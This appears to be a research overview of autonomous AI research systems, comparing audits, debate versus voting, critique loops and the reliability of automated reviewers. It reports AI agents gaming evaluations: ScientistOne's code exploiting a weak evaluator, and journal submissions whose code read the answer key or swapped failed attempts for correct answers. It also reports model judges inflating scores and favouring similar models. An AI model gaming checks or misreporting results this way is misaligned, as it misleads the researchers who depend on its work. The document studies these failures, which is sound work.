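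As ScientistOne's writing agent drafts a paper, it links every number to a line in the experiment log, and a checker compares the two. Of the 639 numbers in the system's 15 papers, 627 matched the log within 5%. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor. Meng and Pfister (2026) explain in *Science One Framework* that Google now presents the system as an experimental prototype under a new name.

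ScientistOne's record on rule-breaking is less clean than the table suggests. In one task, a program had to arrange a data table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. ScientistOne's code moved values between columns in a way the task did not intend, and the evaluator checked only the numbers of rows and characters. One of five language-model judges objected, but the audit counts a violation only if a majority does. Meng and colleagues disclose the case and warn that the audit certainly misses some failures, so a zero means only that it detected no violations.

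FabScore, a framework by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, checks each numerical result and figure label in a finished paper. A coding agent examines and runs the code behind each one, then chooses one of six verdicts. Some verdicts are for claims that nobody can verify, a category that a pass-or-fail result would hide.

### ScientistTwo's perfect score

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) reported a perfect result on the same four checks. ScientistTwo, another Google system, starts from a problem in a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on the published method and writes a new paper, all without human intervention. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems. A run took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

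The audit covered 49 of the resulting papers. Every score was reproducible, no code broke the rules, all 1,814 references were real, and every method section matched its code. To achieve this, ScientistTwo uses one agent to discard rule-breaking solutions, another to find and correct invented references, and a third to compare the paper with the code and send any discrepancies to the writing agent. Without these agents, the system completed 50 papers. One had rule-breaking code, 11 had method sections that did not match the code, and 19 of the 1,840 references were invented.

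The comparison between paper and code made the largest difference. It also leads the writing agent to correct the description to fit the experiment, without changing the evidence.

All three agents target faults that the audit counts, so the perfect score is good evidence that ScientistTwo can remove those faults but weak evidence about any others. Its simulated peer review illustrates the risk of evaluating papers with a reviewer that helped revise them. The automated reviewer whose comments guided the revisions accepted 23 of 49 drafts at first, 39 after one round of revision and 46 after two. A second automated reviewer, which played no part in development, accepted 24, then 36, then 34. The first round increased acceptances by both reviewers, but the second increased them only for the reviewer involved in the revisions. The other reviewer's drop from 36 to 34 could be chance.

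Nine human reviewers also read 33 of the papers and rated them about equal overall to accepted papers by human authors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence comes from the system's developers, and reports finding no public release that others could use to test the system.

### Genuine numbers, no answer

AutoResearchClaw's run on cross-validation, topic T10 in its developers' benchmark, shows what can go wrong even when every number is genuine. The experiment was meant to find which cross-validation method works best for choosing a model when data are scarce, by measuring the bias and variance of each method's estimates.

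All eight methods had a bias and variance of exactly zero. On small samples, different methods should give at least slightly different estimates, so the zeros almost certainly came from a faulty experiment. For instance, code that subtracted each estimate from itself would always produce them.

The register accepted the zeros because the experiment had produced them. The run recorded 51 kinds of measurement, and the numbers in the paper passed the check. Nobody had fabricated anything, but the paper would not have helped a reader choose a cross-validation method.

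The four checks in the Google audit could also have passed it. Running the code again would produce the same zeros, the references could all be real, and an accurate method section would match the faulty code. The claim ledger in ARIS would do better if the paper named a winner, because the results could not support that claim. If the paper stated only that the experiment found no difference, the ledger might mark the claim as supported. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) makes the general point that validity still depends on the research methods and interpretation, even when an auditor can trace every claim to its source.

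### Does a completed workflow amount to science?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish workflow closure from scientific closure in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*. A system achieves workflow closure when it gets from idea to evaluated paper without human intervention, using its own evaluations to decide what to do next. Scientific closure requires that the work meet several objectives that no single score can replace, that validators independent of the producer check it, and that other researchers be able to contest, reuse and build on it.

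Wang and colleagues argue that current systems replace each requirement with something easier to achieve. A single score replaces several objectives, internal review replaces independent validation, and a finished paper replaces acceptance by a field. They call these substitutions objective collapse, validation collapse and acceptance collapse. Each substitution makes the next easier, since a system can check a single score internally, and once internal checks count as sufficient, there is little reason to submit the work to outsiders.

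They rated each of the three collapses as strong or weak in 21 systems. Objective collapse was strong in 17 systems, validation collapse in 15 and acceptance collapse in 19. In ARIS and AutoResearchClaw, objective and acceptance collapse were rated strong. Validation collapse was rated weak in ARIS because it uses reviewers from different model families, and in AutoResearchClaw because it checks citations.

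None of the 21 systems fully avoided any of the collapses, but this partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose them. They set aside domain-specific systems as contrast cases, including some that require a laboratory test, a proof checker or an expert's approval. Four of the contrast cases avoided at least one collapse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from design choices, not from autonomy itself.

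Topic T10 supports their central distinction, because the system completed the workflow but left the scientific question unanswered. It fits their explanation less well. Liu and colleagues describe a broken experiment, not one tuned too closely to a single score. The system's own checker had already flagged the fault without an independent validator, and the final quality review gave the paper 4 out of 10, below the acceptance score.

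Wang and colleagues address the weakness of a warning that cannot stop a run. They argue that even an external check achieves little unless its result controls what the system does next. They propose that each system record who validated every claim, how independent the validator was, and whether the verdict changed the work that followed. For T10, that record would have shown that the warning was correct but had no effect.

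They also anticipate the objection that outside validation is too slow and expensive to use at every step, so they propose keeping internal checks for routine iterations and requiring outside ones where a claim is about to gain scientific standing. An internal check as simple as comparing eight columns of numbers could also block a run at any stage.

For T10, a block would have stopped flawed work before release but left the question about cross-validation open. In a second run on the same topic, Liu and colleagues supplied scripted expert guidance, including an instruction to check that the methods gave different results. That run compared nine procedures, found measurable differences between them and produced a paper that scored 8.

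## Does criticism between agents improve the work?

When a paper scores higher after several rounds of criticism, the cause may be the extra attempts and computing power rather than the criticism itself. To isolate the effect of the criticism, researchers have to compare the system with one that used the same resources without a critic. They have rarely done this for whole research systems, but they have done it several times for short questions with known answers, where debate between agents has mostly failed to beat a simple vote.

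### Research systems with and without critics

Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw with and without its debate panels, keeping the best of three unattended attempts at each of ten topics. Without debate, the average score fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, and the number of acceptable papers fell from three to one. They report a p-value of 0.003 for the difference in scores, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing any other single component lowered the score less.

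The test removed both panels at once, so it cannot show whether the debate over hypotheses or the debate over results mattered more. Liu and colleagues also don't report using the saved computing power for an alternative, such as a single agent that drafts several plans and picks the best.

Extra attempts may help about as much as debate. The full system averaged 5.62 when only the best of three attempts per topic counted, and 4.03 in a separate experiment with one attempt per topic. Liu and colleagues advise against comparing the two experiments, and two of the ten single attempts produced no valid paper, so this comparison is rough.

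They also removed debate together with the component that repairs failed experiments, and they describe the combined effect as larger than the sum of the separate ones. This is true of completion, since all ten topics still produced a paper when only debate was removed, six did when only repair was removed, and four did when both were removed. It isn't true of quality, where the separate losses of 1.37 and 0.79 points add up almost exactly to the combined loss of 2.15. They attribute the larger combined effect to debate leading to more ambitious experiments, which crash more often and need repair.

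A panel can also miss a fault in one run and catch it in another. In the unattended run on cross-validation, the agents accepted their hypotheses without checking whether the eight methods would give distinguishable results. The Contrarian raised that question in the run with scripted expert guidance, although the guidance may have prompted it.

The overnight run of ARIS, in which the reviewer agent's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5, had no comparison run. Yang and colleagues treat it as one trajectory on one paper. They think it shows that the loop can remove unsupported claims and revise a paper in response to criticism. It doesn't show that a reviewer from another model family is better than one from the same family, or that two is the best number of agents. The researcher's expertise, the choice of models and the difficulty of the task could all have affected the outcome.

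Yang and colleagues also borrow from game theory to argue that an external reviewer is harder to fool than a model reviewing itself, though they later call this an analogy, not a formal result. Their planned test would use at least 12 paper drafts and give the same computing budget to self-criticism, two agents running on one model, and two agents from different model families. Three raters would assess the results without knowing which arrangement produced them.

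### SCALAR's three physics problems

*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) studied criticism under more controlled conditions. In its system, SCALAR, an actor (the executor) solves a physics problem and a critic (the reviewer agent) comments on each attempt. A judge that takes no part in the conversation scores each attempt out of 100, with half the points for correctness.

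The problems come from graduate textbooks. One is to find a function that relates a quantum field at two points too far apart for light to connect them. Another is to find the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. The hardest, from a string theory textbook, is to work out how certain operators behave under changes of scale.

The executor received one of 12 personas, each combining a level of expertise (expert, novice or unspecified) with a style of reasoning (meticulous, physically intuitive, sceptical or unspecified). The reviewer agent used one of five feedback styles (adversarial, strict, pedagogical, lenient or unspecified). Each pairing of models had 900 runs, with five runs for each of the 60 combinations on each problem.

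In one pairing, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, served as both executor and reviewer. In another, it reviewed the work of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. In the third, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the work of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Scores rose in all three pairings. The 70B model averaged 67.3 on its first attempt and 80.7 on its last. The 8B model gained almost as much, 13.3 points, and finished at 76.6. To pass, a solution needed at least 80 points in total, at least 40 of the 50 points for correctness, and the right final answer. The table gives the share of runs that passed, including those that passed on the first attempt:

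| Problem | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field at two distant points | 69.0% | 64.7% | 88.0% |
| Lifetime of a particle | 54.3% | 90.7% | 86.6% |
| Operators in string theory | 34.0% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

These rates depend heavily on the judge. The table uses the verdicts of QwQ-32B, an open model, which passed 31% of Haiku's runs on the string theory problem, while Claude Sonnet passed only about 1% of the same runs. Other judges that rescored the conversations also rated the solutions as improved.

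To find where progress stopped, Niarchos and colleagues grouped attempts by score and calculated the average gain for each group after another round of criticism. On the hardest problem, on string theory, the average gain fell to about zero near 63 points for both DeepSeek models, though some runs got past that point. On the easier particle problem, the 8B model also stalled near 63, but the 70B model kept improving until its scores were high.

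The reviewer agent could see the reference solution throughout but had instructions not to reveal it, so Niarchos and colleagues compare the loop to supervised tutoring. An open research problem has no reference solution, so a reviewer would first have to work out what was wrong, and the gains would probably be smaller. The reviewer had the answer and still could not lead the executor to it, which makes the stall near 63 more notable.

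SCALAR also measured improvement only against the executor's own first attempt. Each DeepSeek executor had up to four attempts, and a run ended as soon as the judge passed it. Without any criticism, an executor with a 40% chance of passing on each fresh attempt would pass at least once in four attempts 87% of the time. The study had no comparison group that retried without criticism, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the criticism. The problems are also published exercises, so they may have been in the models' training data.

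### Debate against a vote

Researchers have made the missing comparison for multi-agent debate, a simpler kind of exchange that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But three agents that answer three times each produce nine answers to the single agent's one, so it is fairer to compare debate with taking the most common of several independent answers.

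Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave five agents questions from seven tests covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They compared nine versions of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. The vote scored higher on average for both main models, even though debate used several times as many calls to the model. More rounds of debate did not help either. When every agent read every other agent's answer, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

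For Qwen, the vote's lead comes from one test, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the version of debate that did best overall scored 76%. The two were about level on the other six tests combined. For Llama 3.1-8B, the vote stayed ahead even without arithmetic.

Ferreira and colleagues made the budgets more equal by comparing three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent answers from the same model. They repeated this for 23 small open models. They chose small models because leading models already score so well on such tests that debate has little left to improve.

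| Comparison | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% (best version) | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% (best version) | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, mixed teams of three models | not given | 88.4% | 89.4% |

Debate and voting both clearly beat a single agent in the study of 23 models, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting. This was mainly because the debating agents had to reread one another's answers in every round.

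The results for mixed teams partly support the advice to pair models from different families. On some knowledge tests, a team of weaker models beat its best member by ten points or more. But a vote was enough to get this benefit without any discussion, and debate between three different models scored 1.04 percentage points lower than a vote among the same three.

Technical faults can also distort these comparisons. Long debates exceeded the text limits of some models, so agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting, but the gap almost vanished once Ferreira and colleagues let the models take in more text.

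Some results favour debate over voting. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a form of debate that adds a memory of past experience and gives more weight to confident agents. This method beat voting with the same number of model calls on all three models tested. The memory may have supplied information that independent answers lacked, so the result does not show that discussion alone was responsible. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better on average, but that it helped on many questions and did harm on many others.

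*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that each reviewed their own work in isolation. In one test of a reasoning model, debate raised accuracy from a single agent's 85% to 90% but used 14.6 times as many tokens. In another test, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 75% to 73% after debate but did not change after isolated self-correction. Some agents evidently gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

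### Why debate may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads other agents' answers, it adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it.

Suppose that each of five agents gives a weight of three to the right answer and two to a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent then adds one to the matching weight for each of the five answers, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the weights become six and four, and each agent still has a 60% chance of being right. If four are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Over many debates, these changes cancel out and the average chance stays at 60%.

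The same holds in general. Let *S* be the total weight an agent starts with, *p* its chance of being right, and *N* the number of answers it reads from agents like itself. After one round its expected chance is

(*Sp* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value. A debate can change the agents' views substantially, but it does not tend to bring them closer to the truth.

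A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two answers, the majority is right 68% of the time. With nine agents, it is right 73% of the time. If the five agents debate for one round before voting, their accuracy drops slightly, from 68% to 67%, because the same first answers have influenced them all, whether those answers happened to be right or wrong.

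Voting has its own weakness: it makes the agents' most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If a shared blind spot leaves each of the five agents right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time.

The proof covers identical agents that all read one another's answers. It can fail when some agents don't see others' work, as when three agents are connected in a line and the two at the ends never read each other's answers. It also doesn't account for the quality of an argument, because a careful derivation and a bare guess each add one unit of weight.

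Real debates depart somewhat from the model. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so their debates tended towards the truth. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat. However, voting among independent answers did at least as well when the total number of answers was the same. This is a reason to treat the first round of a critique loop as the most valuable and to ask for evidence that later rounds are worth running.

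### When a reviewer brings new evidence

The proof does not apply to a reviewer agent that runs code. In the invented study of short and long texts, agents that only talked could have strengthened one another's belief that the comparison was fair. But the extra training steps are in the logs whatever the agents believe. They give the executor a reason to revise its belief in one particular direction, so the gains and losses no longer cancel.

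In one experiment, Choi and colleagues pushed agents towards correct answers by using the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Average accuracy in a five-round debate rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the 77% for voting. They also tried steering agents towards the majority's answer, which doesn't require an answer key. This made debate more accurate than usual, but still slightly less accurate than voting.

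SCALAR's reviewer had something close to an answer key, which may help explain its gains. Running code gives a weaker signal, and a badly chosen test can push the executor towards a mistake.

Research on debate provides some indirect support for using reviewers who have extra information. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. The results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no such advantage. The support is indirect because the judge was choosing between two debaters rather than revising its own work, as an executor does.

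Neither Choi and colleagues nor Ferreira and colleagues tested critics that run code, and Ferreira and colleagues list differences in tools and information among their open questions. A direct test would give one group of executors a reviewer with access to the code and logs. Another group would use the same budget for independent attempts and have the same automatic tests for choosing among them. Otherwise, a benefit from the tests would look like a benefit from the reviewer.

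For whole research papers, the nearest equivalent to a vote is to produce several drafts and select the best, which requires a reliable judge. Criticism may therefore still be useful even if debate adds little to the writing, because a reviewer that finds real faults can help choose among the drafts.

### A critical role or a harsh tone?

The word "adversarial" can describe a reviewer's role or its tone. A reviewer agent with an adversarial role must look for faults, which it can do politely. One with an adversarial tone challenges the executor aggressively, whether or not it finds anything wrong.

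SCALAR mostly tested how criticism was delivered, since the reviewer agent had to find errors under all five feedback styles. Strict or adversarial feedback was never reliably the best. When Claude Sonnet reviewed Claude Haiku's work, the pedagogical, lenient and unspecified styles produced higher average scores over the course of a conversation than the strict and adversarial styles. The difference was statistically significant for those scores (p = 0.0009) but not for the share of runs that passed (p = 0.27). The result also comes from only two of the problems, because Haiku rarely solved the third by the main judge's standard.

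Niarchos and colleagues suggest that constructive feedback helps when a stronger model criticises a weaker one, but they found no reliable difference between feedback styles when the 70B DeepSeek model reviewed the much smaller 8B model. A gap in ability may therefore not be enough for constructive feedback to help, and the effect may be specific to the two Claude models.

The styles also differed in more than tone. The adversarial reviewer demanded a justification for every step, the strict one gave the correction for each error, and the pedagogical one asked leading questions. Precise corrections might improve an executor's work and needless demands might harm it, whatever the tone. A cleaner experiment would give the executor the same list of faults in several tones.

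Hostile instructions can make agents report less agreement without changing their conclusions. Qian asked committees of two or three models to discuss 50 questions of opinion, with instructions either to seek common ground or to test one another's positions with hostility. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every type of committee, members ended with their initial answer in more than 90% of comparisons.

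The study used opinion questions, which have no right answer, so it does not show whether hostility makes agents more accurate. It does give designers a reason to be careful with stopping rules that rely on a reviewer's stated verdict, because a reviewer agent told to be hostile might write "not ready" more often without having found more faults. An executor might also say it accepts a criticism but leave the work unchanged, so the supervisor has to compare the versions.

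There is less evidence about the critic's role. The closest test is AutoResearchClaw's, which removed agents assigned to challenge hypotheses and question results. But it also removed the Innovator and Optimist agents, so the loss of quality can't be attributed to the missing critics alone.

Giving an agent a persona that changes how it is supposed to think is different from giving it a separate job, such as a Skeptic's check for statistical significance. In SCALAR, the averages for the 70B model's 12 personas ranged only from 69.4 to 74.1, no more than chance would produce. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas made small models worse, with average accuracy falling from 84.4% in ordinary debate to 81.9%. Teams with three nearly identical personas did worst of all.

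The severity levels in ARIS combine the reviewer agent's role, tone and access. If the harshest level found more faults, the agent's extra access to the repository might be the reason. A researcher can grant that access without the hostility. Niarchos and colleagues recommend a similar approach for physics: keep the correct parts of a solution, name the missing check, such as units or a known special case, and only then raise the standard.

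## What do reviewing agents catch, and what do they miss?

A reviewer agent is useful if it objects to flawed work more often than to sound work. Counting the faults it finds is not enough to show this, because a reviewer that objected to everything would find them all. The broadest evidence comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026), in which agents did the research, refereeing and editing.

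### A journal run by agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a chat workspace and a preprint server, where researchers post papers before formal review, for twelve weeks. The project began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People chose the topics and set up the hardware and budgets, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most experiments trained or examined language models of at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

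The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Some agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. Before the papers came out, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly made 32 corrections to their own claims, often within hours of announcing a result. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An agent has less reason to defend a mistake if it loses no credit for a failed hypothesis. But nobody knows how many errors went uncorrected, so the 32 corrections don't give a detection rate.

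In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model usage, less than four cents each. When the credit ran out and the referees stopped work, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. In one, the program that verified answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

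A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### What is an objection worth?

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69%), but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%).

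The likelihood ratio, which is one rate divided by the other, measures how far an objection should change a supervisor's mind. Here it is 0.69 / 0.63, or about 1.1. A supervisor who thought a draft had an even chance of being broken should raise that estimate only to 52% after an objection, and lower it only to 45% if the referee raises none. With 16 drafts of each kind, the true ratio could be somewhat higher, or the two rates could be equal.

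The referees' objections had some basis, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation and a referee could still point to it. The editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A critique loop that ends only when such objections stop could therefore run to its round limit on a paper that needs no further work.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found almost the same ratio with more data. They took projects from two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist, and assembled 200 cases for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. Where the systems rarely or never committed a fault, the researchers inserted it by hand. An automated reviewer then looked for the fault, either in the paper alone or in the paper together with the logs and code. The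 table gives the share of faulty and sound projects that it flagged, and the likelihood ratio of a flag:

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty, sound | Ratio | Paper, logs and code: faulty, sound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67%, 52% | 1.3 | 87%, 42% | 2.1 |
| Letting test data leak into training | 47%, 56% | 0.8 | 83%, 22% | 3.8 |
| Using a misleading metric | 42%, 44% | 1.0 | 76%, 29% | 2.6 |
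| Picking the best test result afterwards | 32%, 25% | 1.3 | 67%, 27% | 2.5 |
| All four | 47%, 44% | 1.1 | 78%, 30% | 2.6 |

The reviewer was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code.

Even a ratio of 2.6 leaves many false alarms when faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, the reviewer with the logs and code would flag 78 of them, but also 270 of the 900 sound papers, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. With the paper alone, 11% would be correct, hardly better than the 10% expected from choosing papers at random. A flag is a reason to open the files, but a supervisor who rejected every flagged paper would discard mostly sound work.

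The reviewer in this test was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much stronger models now exist. Its instructions named the fault and described how to recognise it, which is help that an ordinary reviewer lacks. A stronger model would probably do better with the logs and code, but it would have less room to improve with the paper alone, because no reader can count discarded runs that the paper does not mention. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concluded that an automated reviewer of text "cannot be trusted in isolation", and found three kinds of failure by giving reviewers the artifacts.

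### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

The agents in the society were worse at interpretation than at arithmetic. Maier reports that of 552 abstracts describing null results (no statistically significant effect), 68% treated the result as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from a service that had limited their requests, and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

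The journal's referees noticed part of this problem and flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions. If most papers overclaimed, the flags were mostly right, but with so many papers flagged, an editor still has to work out which ones have a serious problem.

Agents can also recognise this kind of mistake in their own work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compared agents' final self-reviews with human experts' criticisms. In one of its two case studies, the expert's main complaint was that the agent's paper generalised too far from limited experiments. The agent's self-review had made a similar point about its null result, which rested on six hand-designed statistics.

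Faults in a study's design are harder to detect from its files. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a training setting all at once, then credits the improvement to the method. The code runs, the numbers match and the significance test is correct, but the experiment cannot show which change was responsible. According to the survey, systems now calculate significance automatically, but judging whether the test is appropriate is still not automated.

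### Why three reviewers may be little better than one

One response to an unreliable reviewer is to add more reviewers. If three reviewer agents each miss 30% of errors, independently of one another, all three miss a given error only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20% of errors are in a shared blind spot, where no reviewer can see them, and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% of errors overall, because 20% plus 12.5% of the remaining 80% makes 30%. But together they miss about 20%. In general, if *b* is the share of errors in the blind spot, *m* the rate at which each reviewer misses other errors, and *k* the number of reviewers, the share that all of them miss is

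*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 20.0% |

A second reviewer catches most of the errors that the first missed and the group is able to catch, and the next eight add almost nothing. Agreement among reviewers can also mislead a supervisor. If half of all drafts contain a serious error and reviewers never raise false alarms, a draft approved by three independent reviewers still has a 2.6% chance of containing one, and the chance rises to 17% if the reviewers share the blind spot.

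Testing each reviewer separately can't distinguish the two cases, since each reviewer misses 30% of errors in either case. A designer could instead plant known errors and count how often two reviewers miss the same one. Both would miss about 9% of the errors if they were independent, and 21% if they shared the blind spot. This test can only reveal blind spots that the designer thought to check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models do share errors. The study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some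 agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest and the answer key may contain mistakes. But a reviewer that makes the same mistake as the executor will not correct it, whatever the reason.

These results complicate the advice to pair models from different families, because doing so can reduce the overlap in their errors but leaves most of it. On the first set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raising agreement by about 5 points. On the second set, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, but models with neither in common agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

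Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what this overlap does to a judge. They started from an existing measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead do so on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. Nine models then judged other models' written answers without an answer key.

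Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them (average correlation 0.84). This was partly justified because some of the similar models were also more accurate, but the relationship held for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

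Both teams found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, and the figures may not apply to current ones. But if the trend has continued, two leading models of late 2026 would share more of their remaining errors than two leading models of 2024 did.

Teams of agents also converge on the same ideas. In controlled trials in the society of agents, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Torres reports in *No. 036* (2026) of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* that Yue Shen's team in a protein-design competition used separate agents to coordinate, execute and review. The reviewing agent helped, but it did not guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions.

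Some of this convergence depends on how people organise the agents. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) found that groupthink occurs in teams of agents, and that a simple system tends to get stuck in one line of reasoning. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that deliberately explored alternatives before a team checked each promising answer solved 78%. Organising agents that run on the same model in this way may also reduce the blind spots they share, though the test measured problem-solving, not error detection.

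### Models give higher marks than experts

NORA is an automated system for spatial data science, which studies data about places. One agent writes and another reviews in a separate conversation, with no access to the writer's reasoning. To evaluate three of the resulting papers, *NORA* (2026) collected scores from six human experts and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts gave an average of 6.01 out of 10 and the models 7.73. The gap varied greatly between criteria:

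| Criterion | Experts | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 5.2 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Writing | 5.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Novelty | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Coverage of earlier work | 6.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Significance | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Figures | 5.9 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Code | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

The experts disagreed by more than this. One gave every paper an average above 8, and another gave one paper 3.9. Still, each of the three models gave a higher average than five of the six experts.

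One of the papers has the kind of fault that a reviewer could miss. It used street-view photographs to measure ground-floor heights in a New Jersey town at risk of flooding. NORA took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and did not detect that many of the town's buildings were missing. The omission affected every later statistic. A reviewer with all the code and results could have found them consistent, because the evidence of the omission was in official property records that NORA had not used. Experts gave the paper 4.7 for rigour and the models gave it 8.0, though the scores alone don't show whether the missing buildings were the reason.

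*Agent Laboratory* (2025), an earlier comparison using older models, found a similar gap. Human reviewers scored papers 2.3 points lower on average than automated reviewers did, and the human scores did not predict the automated ones. A supervisor therefore can't correct inflated automated scores by subtracting a couple of points. In the NORA comparison, that subtraction would have been far too large for code and too small for rigour.

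Model reviewers may also favour papers written by models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they accepted 78% of papers by models and 49% of papers by people. The papers by models may have been better, but the preference for similar models that Goel and colleagues measured is a reason to suspect bias.

This matters for one of the best-known results from the society of agents. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. The evidence came from a blind comparison in which two Gemini models read the text of 202 agent papers and their matched human preprints and scored each out of 10. The agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher for matching claims to evidence, 2.01 higher for experimental rigour and 1.27 higher for reproducible detail. They scored 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30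 lower for significance.

But these judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same study failed a simple check with scrambled words. In the NORA comparison, models and experts also differed more on rigour than on any other criterion.

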